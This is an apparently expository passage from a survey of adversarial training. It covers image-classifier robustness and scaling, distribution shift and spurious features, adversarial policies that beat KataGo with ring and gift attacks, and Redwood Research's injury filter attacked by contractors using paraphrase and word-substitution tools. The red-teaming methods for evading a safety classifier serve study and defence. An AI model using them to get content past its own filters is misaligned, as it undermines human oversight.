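A network that withstands this search might still fail against a better one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Some use the network's gradients and others only its outputs. The leaderboard reports robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly after all four attacks. This figure can overstate a network's resistance but never understate it, since a fifth attack might succeed where the four failed. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit attacks adapted to a particular defence, because developers could otherwise end up tuning their defences to AutoAttack. AutoAttack is thus a held-out test of the search method only, since the threat model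 stays the same as in training.

### What more compute bought

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023, and the best networks were often very large ones from industrial laboratories. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much longer compute could drive this progress. They trained 320 networks with between 36 and 266 million parameters, varying the number of attack steps from one to ten, the length of training, the loss, and whether a million computer-generated pictures supplemented the real ones. The computation per network spanned two orders of magnitude. They then divided that range into 19 bins, took the best network in each, and fitted a curve:

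$$\text{robust accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, so a network at 60% would rise to a little over 61%. If the curve held exactly, going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute. That figure is very sensitive to rounding in the exponent, so it's safer to conclude only that the increase would be far too large. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute. Debenedetti and colleagues note that ordinary training gets much better returns from added compute.

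Their own results suggest one reason to be less gloomy. Networks trained with the extra computer-generated pictures had a much better scaling curve, and a million such pictures is not many by later standards. But their failure to reproduce a published result is a reason for caution about the whole literature. Their best network reached 60.14%, below the 63.58% reported for a published recipe. When they rebuilt that recipe, they got 59.92% and could not explain the difference. They suspect that some leading methods depend on small details of the training set-up.

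Bartoldson and colleagues ran a larger study of scaling at about the same time. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, hundreds of runs in all, and fitted a formula for the loss after training. For generated pictures of perfect quality it reads

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the step size above.) The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second as the data grow, and $E$ stays whatever developers spend. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of generated pictures that the researchers had kept out of the fit.

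According to the fit, developers with good data should increase network size and data at about the same rate, and the previous record-holder was too large for its data. A 79-million-parameter network trained with the same compute as that 267-million-parameter record-holder scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. A larger run on 500 million samples reached 73.71%. Better use of compute therefore improved resistance, but three points over the previous record is a modest gain for a training run of more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations on thumbnail-sized images.

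These figures are old, but scores have hardly changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the networks in RobustBench's catalogue with ordinary classifiers. Of the 98 networks the catalogue lists for this test, none dates from after 2024, and the most robust scores 75.28%. Perhaps the problem has become too expensive, or perhaps researchers have moved on to language models; the catalogue doesn't show which. Bunzel focuses on how much ordinary accuracy the robust networks lose. On unaltered pictures, the leading network scores 93.6%, about six points below the best ordinary classifier, and the networks in this test average 7.6 points less than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

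All these curves plot success against a fixed set of attacks with a fixed limit as defence compute grows, so they support the claim that failures on a known kind of attack fall slowly with compute. Researchers have since studied, in language models, whether defence keeps pace when the attacker also uses more compute.

### Pictures that no longer fit their label

Because of the constant $E$ in the formula, predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with an unlimited network and unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors at the time. That is nearly a billion times the compute of their largest run, so the estimate depends on the curve holding far beyond the data used to fit it.

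To test whether the plateau was real or a fault in the fit, the team looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. On average, the humans did 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Assuming people would label all the other test pictures correctly, average human accuracy under attack is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

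The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In about two fifths of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear image of something else, so the network and most of the humans made the same mistake. The rest showed nothing clearly recognisable. A change of 8 in each colour value is small, but in a picture with so few pixels it can evidently be enough to change what the picture shows.

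Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid pictures therefore account for most of the gap between the predicted ceiling and 100%, but less than a third of the network's current failures. The other 1,902 failures are on pictures that people could still recognise. The 90% figure is only a rough limit because the study is small, its human labellers all belonged to the research team, and the attack targeted the network, not the people. The authors acknowledge the small number of labellers and have put some of the pictures online so that others can try labelling them.

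Adversarial training grades the network against each picture's original label, which assumes that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. The invalid pictures show that this assumption can fail, and when it does, a correct answer counts as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create such pictures, in which case a stronger adversary would teach the network some wrong labels. The maze experiments avoided this problem because a program could check in any maze whether the mouse had reached the cheese. Without such a check, a developer can rely less on the original answer as the adversary is allowed to move further from the original situation.

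### Photographs that nobody attacked

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to real ones. They evaluated 204 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the networks had some special training for robustness, such as adversarial training. The natural shifts used only unmodified images: a new test set collected using ImageNet's original method (ImageNetV2), household objects photographed in unusual positions and places (ObjectNet), and frames from videos.

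A network that is better in general will usually also do better on a new test set, and Taori and colleagues didn't want to count that as robustness. They used 78 ordinary networks to fit a baseline $\beta$, which predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard one, and defined two measures:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),\qquad \tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

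Effective robustness, $\rho$, is how far a network's accuracy on the shifted set exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts. Relative robustness, $\tau$, is how much the special training changed the network's accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on the standard set and 64% on the shifted one. After adversarial training it scores 62% and 55%, while ordinary networks that score 62% on the standard set typically score 49% on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is then +6 points and its relative robustness is −9 points. The adversarially trained network loses less accuracy under the shift, but the original is still more accurate on shifted images.

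Something similar happened with the videos. The test took a frame and its near neighbours, which look almost identical to a person, and counted the worst answer. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other, so resistance to small artificial changes extended to small natural ones. Average relative robustness, for networks of one standard design, was −8.5 and −0.7.

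On shifts that are not small, the link mostly disappeared. Across the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to projected gradient descent and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of ordinary photographs, was −0.05, which is practically zero. Only training on much more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped inconsistently. Its best result on ImageNetV2, with 300 million training images, was to reduce the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Adding more images or categories of the same kind made no difference to effective robustness, at least up to the size of the standard ImageNet set.

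In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) thought this too pessimistic about artificial changes in general. They built four new test sets, covering artistic renditions of objects (including paintings, embroidery and toys), blurry photographs, shopfronts from different countries, years and cameras, and clothes seen at different sizes and angles. Networks trained on heavily distorted pictures improved on two of these sets, but no method helped on every shift. On the renditions, a combination of two distortion methods cut the error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%, and every method that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. On the clothes, no method did much better than ordinary accuracy predicted. When networks trained on pictures from North America were tested on shopfronts in France, error rates roughly doubled whichever distortion the researchers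 had used.

In their comparison, adversarial training raised the error rate on renditions from 63.9% to 68.6%, and on ordinary photographs of the same categories from 7.9% to 25.1%. The gap between the two sets therefore shrank, which would look like a success if only the gap were reported. Taori and colleagues tested other networks on the same renditions and found one adversarially trained network that beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. That network also had a modified architecture, so it is hard to tell how much the adversarial training contributed. Together, the two results don't justify a general conclusion that adversarial training helps or that it hurts. Renditions mainly change an object's texture, so a method that makes networks rely less on fine texture could well help with them while doing nothing for French shopfronts.

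Both of these studies date from 2020, and larger pre-trained models have since become much better at handling many natural shifts. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested the robustness of CLIP, a model pre-trained on an enormous and varied collection of images. After adaptation to a new task, CLIP did very well on data similar to the data used for adaptation. But even a mild shift of a kind rare in its pre-training data could hurt its performance disproportionately, and more than that of networks trained from scratch. Adapting CLIP to that shift improved its robustness in general. Scale seems to help here mainly by bringing more situations into training, which fits what Taori and colleagues found about varied data.

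### Resistance in unfamiliar surroundings

While the studies above measured whether adversarial training helps when there is no attack, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether resistance to attack carries over to a new domain. They trained networks on several domains, such as photographs and paintings of the same objects, then attacked them on images from a domain left out of training. The perturbation limit was 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ordinary training and after adversarial training with projected gradient descent. "Attacked" means under AutoAttack.

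| Dataset | Ordinary training, new domain, not attacked | Adversarial training, new domain, not attacked | Adversarial training, training domains, attacked | Adversarial training, new domain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |

Under attack in the new domain, the ordinary networks got almost everything wrong, so a good deal of resistance clearly carried over in the first three datasets. Part of the fall in the last column comes from pictures that the adversarially trained network already got wrong without an attack, not from a loss of resistance. In PACS, about 82% of the pictures that this network labelled correctly in the training domains were still labelled correctly under attack, compared with about 75% in the new domain. The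 shares are 73% and 65% in OfficeHome, and 74% and 68% in VLCS.

The exception is TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras in different places, where the share fell from 74% to 14%. Alhamoud and colleagues found that visual similarity between the training domains and the new one was a poor guide to how well resistance would carry over, so a developer could not easily have predicted this drop by comparing the pictures. In a medical application with a real shift, however, adversarial training made resistance carry over significantly better, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

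The first two columns show that, in every dataset, adversarial training made the network somewhat worse at recognising objects in the new domain when nobody was attacking it. Its resistance to small pixel changes did carry over to the new domain. The image literature offers few clearer examples of a network gaining this resistance without getting better at labelling unfamiliar pictures.

### How adversarial training can favour the background

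Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network rely more on incidental details, such as the grass behind a cow. They distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which only accompany it in the training data.

Their theory uses a very simple model that predicts a number $Y$ by a weighted sum of features, $\langle X,\theta\rangle$. An adversary may change the features by a total amount $\epsilon$, and the loss is the squared error. The worst the adversary can do is

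$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error without an attack. The second is the error the attack adds, which depends only on the budget $\epsilon$ and on how the model distributes its weights. The norm used to measure the weights, $\|\theta\|_q$, depends on the type of limit placed on the adversary. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.

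Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and the two always have the same value in training. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and a model that puts a weight of ½ on each feature make identical predictions in training, but they differ in how vulnerable they are to attack.

| Adversary's limit | What the damage depends on | Weight 1 on the core feature | Weight ½ on each feature |
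|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_1$ | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, the adversary must divide a limited total change among the features, so a model that also uses the spurious feature is harder to attack, and adversarial training moves weight onto that feature. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the adversary can change a second feature without changing the first any less, so the model gains nothing by splitting its weight. It does gain from using the spurious feature if that feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions, and the sum of the weights falls from 1 to 0.33. The adversary's changes are then small relative to the spurious feature's normal range. Wherever adversarial training moves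 weight onto the spurious feature, the model predicts less well when a new environment breaks the link between the two features, because part or all of its prediction then depends on something irrelevant.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, a larger attack budget made the model rely more on the spurious features. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, this happened only after the researchers scaled up those features.

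The theory alone is limited evidence about real networks, which are not weighted sums. The researchers also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks that measure reliance on the object and on the background. These classifiers consistently relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger for those trained with an $\ell_2$ limit than with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, consistent with the theory. In another experiment, stronger spurious correlations in the training data led to better accuracy under attack, as long as the same correlations held in the test data.

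This problem is worse than the one in the mazes, where training had no levels that separated the proxy goal from the intended one, and so gave no signal against the proxy. In image classification, the adversary can supply a signal in favour of the spurious feature, and a larger attack budget strengthens that signal. Developers who judged progress by robust accuracy on familiar data would still see an improvement.

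*Auto-ART* (2026) claims that testing networks under several kinds of limit on the adversary exposes worst-case failures that testing under one limit misses. It applies the idea to ten RobustBench networks trained under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Such tests are a useful check on resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but they only change pixels slightly, so they would not reveal that a network had learned to recognise grass.

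### Widening the allowed set

If small pixel changes are too narrow a threat model, developers can let the adversary change more. In distributionally robust optimisation, it chooses among whole distributions of examples:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the set of distributions the developer wants to protect against. Taori and colleagues describe two versions. In one, $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. In the other, the developer divides the data into groups, and the adversary picks the group with the highest average loss.

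Training against small pixel changes is a special case of the first version, in which the distributions are those reachable by changing each picture by at most the allowed amount. If the limit applies to the average change instead, the adversary can leave most pictures alone and change a few by a lot.

The group version addresses spurious features more directly. Suppose 95% of the training pictures of cows show them on grass and 5% show them on a beach. A classifier that recognises only grass has an average error of 5% on cows, which ordinary training may leave uncorrected. If cows on beaches form a separate group, the same classifier has a worst-group error of 100%, which training has to address. The arithmetic is the same as for the rare distinguishing levels in the mazes, and the guarantee again covers only distributions in $\mathcal U$.

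To use the group version, developers must know beforehand which feature might mislead the network, know which group each training example belongs to, and have at least some examples in every group. Someone who knows all this about the cows has already largely discovered the proxy. The distance version doesn't require a list of suspicious features, but it needs a measure of distance and a radius. If distance means differences between pixels, a cow on a beach is very far from a cow on grass, and a radius large enough to include it will also include countless meaningless pictures that the network would have to handle. Widening the set also leaves the grading problem unsolved, since a sufficiently altered picture may need a new label.

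A group can also have high loss without high regret. If its pictures are too blurred to recognise, its loss will stay high however long the network trains, and an adversary that maximises loss will keep choosing it, much as the failure-seeking adversary kept choosing unsolvable mazes. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each group would fix this, but nobody knows what that loss is.

Li and colleagues tested GroupDRO, the group method of Sagawa and colleagues, on data outside its training groups. They trained networks on clean handwritten digits and on digits with the lightest of ten levels of noise, using ordinary training and more than twenty methods designed for unfamiliar domains, including GroupDRO. They selected the networks that did best at the fourth level, then tested them at the fifth and sixth, where the noise was of the same kind and only a little stronger. With a small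 network, GroupDRO's accuracy fell from 74.0% at the fourth level to 50.3% at the fifth and 29.9% at the sixth, while ordinary training fell from 77.8% to 47.7% and 26.5%. With a larger network, GroupDRO fell from 82.4% to 53.1% and 30.5%, while ordinary training did better at all three levels, with 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8%.

The method's guarantee never covered the heavier noise, so this result doesn't count against it. But the experiment gives less reason to expect that training a network for the worst of a few known cases will make it robust more broadly. Adding more noise levels to the training data reduced the problem but did not come close to solving it.

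### From features to goals

Whether a classifier that labels cows by the grass around them has misgeneralised a goal depends on the definition. It can qualify under the behavioural definition of Shah and colleagues, provided the network can recognise cows and a little tuning would bring that ability out. Some evidence suggests that such networks often have the ability. Moayeri and colleagues cite work in which ordinarily trained networks had learned the core features even though they favoured the spurious ones, and brief fine-tuning on data without the spurious feature made them rely on it much less. The CoinRun agent that asked a mentor for help, by contrast, had apparently never learned to represent the coin.

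Most results on natural shifts don't show why the network failed. When accuracy drops on ObjectNet, the network may be relying on the usual background, which resembles a wrong goal, or it may be unable to recognise a chair lying on its side, which resembles a missing capability. One accuracy figure can't distinguish these explanations. The background tests of Moayeri and colleagues come closer because they vary the object and the background separately, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the wall.

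The image results are discouraging for anyone hoping that adversarial training will generalise on its own. Networks' accuracy under attack rose by about thirty percentage points over the years, but this robustness had almost no relation to performance on a fresh set of photographs. If learning to resist attacks within a narrow threat model generally led a system to learn what its developers meant, these results should have shown some sign of it.

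These results are weaker evidence about agents. A classifier gives a single answer and doesn't have to pursue anything over many steps, so the experiments can't show whether adversarial training would correct a system that competently pursues the wrong thing. The networks were also small by current standards and had only the labels to indicate the purpose of their task, whereas a language model can be given a description of what its developers want. And the failures come from adversaries that could not produce a distinguishing situation. Changing each colour value by up to 8 can't move a cow from a meadow to a beach, so the results leave open what an adversary could achieve if it could move the cow and still had the right label.

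## Go programs: training against one exploit and meeting the next

The adversaries for image classifiers could only change pixels slightly, and even those changes sometimes made the correct label doubtful. In the board game Go, an adversary can steer play towards any position that legal moves allow, and the rules determine who has won. The best programs also play far better than any human. Go is therefore a good test of whether adversarial training on a few examples of a weakness can remove the whole weakness. The evidence here concerns resistance to attack. The programs play to win throughout, as intended, but their evaluation of which stones are safe fails to generalise.

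### What self-play leaves out

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these experiments began, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these suggestions and estimates to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much the program searches before each move.

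KataGo learned through self-play, playing against itself and training on the results. This looks like adversarial training, since each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, both sides share one network. If the network wrongly rates some kind of group as safe, neither side will attack such a group, and the mistake never leads to a loss. Positions that would expose the mistake therefore rarely come up in training, and an opponent who creates them produces a distribution shift. Similarly, an antagonist in the maze experiments could share the agent's proxy goal.

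### An adversary that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to find such positions.

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim.
2. When it searches, it uses its own network for its own moves and queries the victim's network to predict the replies. It cannot see the victim's weights.
3. It trains only on its own moves, so it learns to beat the victim instead of imitating it.
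4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or to one that searches more.

The first exploit made KataGo, playing without search, pass too early and lose on points. The researchers wrote a rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the attack on the patched program and found another exploit that was much harder to fix.

In the new attack, the adversary builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it first, as an amateur easily would. Yet it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

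The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It loses to human amateurs, so its wins don't come from being better at Go overall. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor). The researchers estimated that this was about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate put it at 10%.

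Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the attack to beat several other leading programs. The weakness is a pattern that a person can describe and recognise, so it is reasonable to hope that a program could learn to recognise it too.

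### Training on hand-built positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Online players contributed more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, according to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended networks, and it won 47% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

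Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this contest for another year in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, but they trained two new adversaries that beat it. One used a new version of the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other used the "gift" attack and won 91% at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

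The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the new ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine reproduced this attack by hand against the December network at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt.

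This last adversary took 9% as much compute as its victim, counting the training of both from the start. That ratio understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defence, because most of KataGo's training had nothing to do with the defence. Between the last undefended network and the May 2024 one, KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days. If 0.3% of the games started from hand-built positions and took as much compute as the others, the defence used about 55 GPU-days. Adapting the adversary to the May network took 293 GPU-days, on top of the 3,378 already used for its predecessor. On this rough estimate, the attack took more compute than the defence, but the defence relied on other people to find the attacks first.

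### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next automated the search for attacks. They started from the undefended 2022 network and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Then they trained the adversary against the improved victim.

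Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, and it generally beat all the earlier adversaries too. The victims remained vulnerable when they used very little search. The defence also made them somewhat weaker at ordinary play, as the original network won 66% of games against the final victim when both used the same amount of search.

No victim trained against the ninth adversary, so it served as a fresh test of the final program. This adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate victims. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, but it still learned a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. The other won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. At 4,096 visits,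 the nine rounds therefore gave substantial protection against these two attacks but much less against the ninth adversary.

Training the victims over all nine rounds took 282 GPU-days. Training the adversaries they faced, including the original one, took about 6,330, so the defence used roughly 6,600 GPU-days in total. The ninth adversary's own round took 1,005 GPU-days, about 15% of that total. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days from its random start, or 21%. An attacker could therefore beat the program with much less compute than the defence had used, although the adversary that succeeded at high search also built on training from the previous rounds.

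### A different architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After 563 GPU-days of self-play, and with enough search, the program played at the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

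The original adversary had never played the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, a version adapted to the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers also built a ring by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When they broke the ring by swapping one stone, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. On such a small board, the distance between stones is unlikely to explain the error.

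The transformer had another weakness, in a notoriously difficult opening, and lost one game to a professional largely because of it. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until the developer added positions from that opening to the training data, and the transformer had trained without them. Self-play can evidently miss positions that matter even in games where nobody is looking for an exploit.

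Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it lowered the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. But those games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, so the result concerns a known attack. KataGo's first defence looked even better against a known attack.

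The table compares the defended programs at 65,536 visits, with all training in GPU-days.

| Defended program | Program's whole training | Fresh adversary's whole training | Part added for this attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 293 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | 7,337 | 1,005 | 42% |
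| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 409 | 78% |

The third row counts the adversaries from earlier rounds on both sides because the victim trained against them and the ninth adversary was developed from them.

### Why the lesson stayed narrow

Rings can differ in size, position, the shape and strength of the stones inside, and the state of the surrounding groups. An adversary that has found one winning combination gets little reward for finding others. The new ring attack on the December 2023 network, for example, almost always used the same shape inside the ring. A victim trained on such games therefore gets many copies of a few variants.

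People see the variants as the same problem with the same solution, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks' learned representations do not generalise smoothly between them. The nine rounds of adversarial training produced somewhat broader resistance than training on the hand-built positions. The ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against, while the ring adversary made to beat that KataGo won 5% against the nine-round program.

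One reading is that the victims needed more variety and more compute. There were only nine rounds, and every adversary descended from the same original. Several of the later adversaries trained only against victims that searched very little, so they may have taught those victims little about stronger attacks. Attacks also seem to have required more compute over time. The first adversary took 238 GPU-days to advance to victims with 1,024 visits, whereas the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days to reach victims with 512 visits. The researchers had changed the rules for advancing, so this comparison is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues likewise found that each gain in win rate took more compute against a defended KataGo, and thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting the program take a prohibitive amount of compute.

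If this reading is right, the next step is to find attacks with less compute, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two methods that might help. MADRID searches for situations in which an agent fails, and does so without training an adversary. MAESTRO builds a curriculum by choosing opponents and environments together. A Go program trained with either method would still need to be tested against a newly trained adversary.

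The other reading is that more rounds of the same kind would never close the gap, because the network learns each variant separately and there are too many variants to cover. The May 2024 KataGo supports this reading, because it had trained for almost a year and a half on ring positions from several sources, yet an attacker needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to beat it with a new ring. The gift attack is a problem for both readings, since a program that handled every ring could still lose to it.

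The experiments don't settle the matter, because nobody has measured how the compute needed to find a new attack grows over dozens or hundreds of rounds. Attack training also progressed unpredictably. The original adversary made little headway for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked, so a stalled attack is weak evidence that a defence is sound. The results are strong evidence against the idea that a few rounds would teach a network the general concept of a ring. More rounds would probably increase the compute an attack needs, but there is little reason to expect complete resistance unless the network also learns more from each example. Tseng and colleagues recommend working on both the number of rounds and how much the network learns from each example. They also suggest training methods that keep a varied population of opponents, which could discover the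 ring without outside help.

### How far Go resembles open-ended tasks

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for defenders. An attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are already very strong, and making them harder to exploit need not weaken their ordinary play. Games are also scored without error. If adversarial training struggles under these conditions, it will probably struggle more in tasks where developers cannot agree on what counts as success.

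Even in Go, the rules determine exactly who has won only at the end of the game. Proving whether a group can survive takes a specialised solver, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses the difficulties these solvers have on 19 by 19 boards. Go programs get around this in training by playing many games to the end, but developers can't replay a company's decisions or a patient's treatment that way.

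In other respects, Go exaggerates the danger. The adversary chooses every second move and can practise for thousands of games against a frozen copy of its victim, whereas a shift such as a pandemic is not aimed at a system's weakest point. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring. A trained adversary's high win rate therefore does not show how often a system will fail in ordinary use.

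Go also lacks the central feature of goal misgeneralisation. KataGo loses the ring because it misjudges the position, and correcting that error would make it better at winning, which is already its goal. An agent with a proxy goal may judge its situation accurately and still pursue the wrong goal. The experiments do provide evidence about whether training against some failures prevents related ones, which matters for both problems. But the Go networks, like the image classifiers, learned only from examples and results, while a human novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation.

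## Language-model classifiers: how fast defence cost grows against attack cost

The Go experiments did not show how fast the compute needed for a new attack grows as developers use more compute for defence. Language models that sort texts into categories take much less compute to train and attack than Go programs, so researchers can measure this growth across many model sizes and amounts of compute. This evidence again concerns resistance to attack. The attacker changes the text without changing its correct label, and the classifier fails by mislabelling the text, not by pursuing a goal of its own.

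### Human attackers against an injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a system that would never fail catastrophically in use. A language model continued fan-fiction stories by a sentence. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury to a character, and the system discarded sentences that scored too high. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used an injurious sentence getting past the classifier.

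The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled story snippets. Three rounds of attack followed.

1. Contractors wrote snippets that they believed to be injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 snippets for training.
2. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This gave another 12,514.
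3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave another 4,904.

After each round, people labelled the new snippets and the researchers trained a new classifier on examples from all the attacks so far. The labellers judged only 46% of the first-round snippets to be injurious, so many of the supposed failures were borderline or not failures at all.

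Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to fool the classifier. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that contractors had made against earlier versions. The examples that fooled it worked nearly as well on those versions, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones rather than side effects of the training.

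Doubling an attacker's working time is a real gain, but it falls far short of high reliability. The researchers also tested every version on 100,033 new snippets not designed to fool it. Of the 2,447 injurious ones, each version missed two or three. Adversarial training brought no measurable improvement on ordinary text, though with so few errors the test could hardly have detected one. Much of the low error rate came from a very strict threshold, with the system rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters still found the remaining ones about as good as unfiltered ones.

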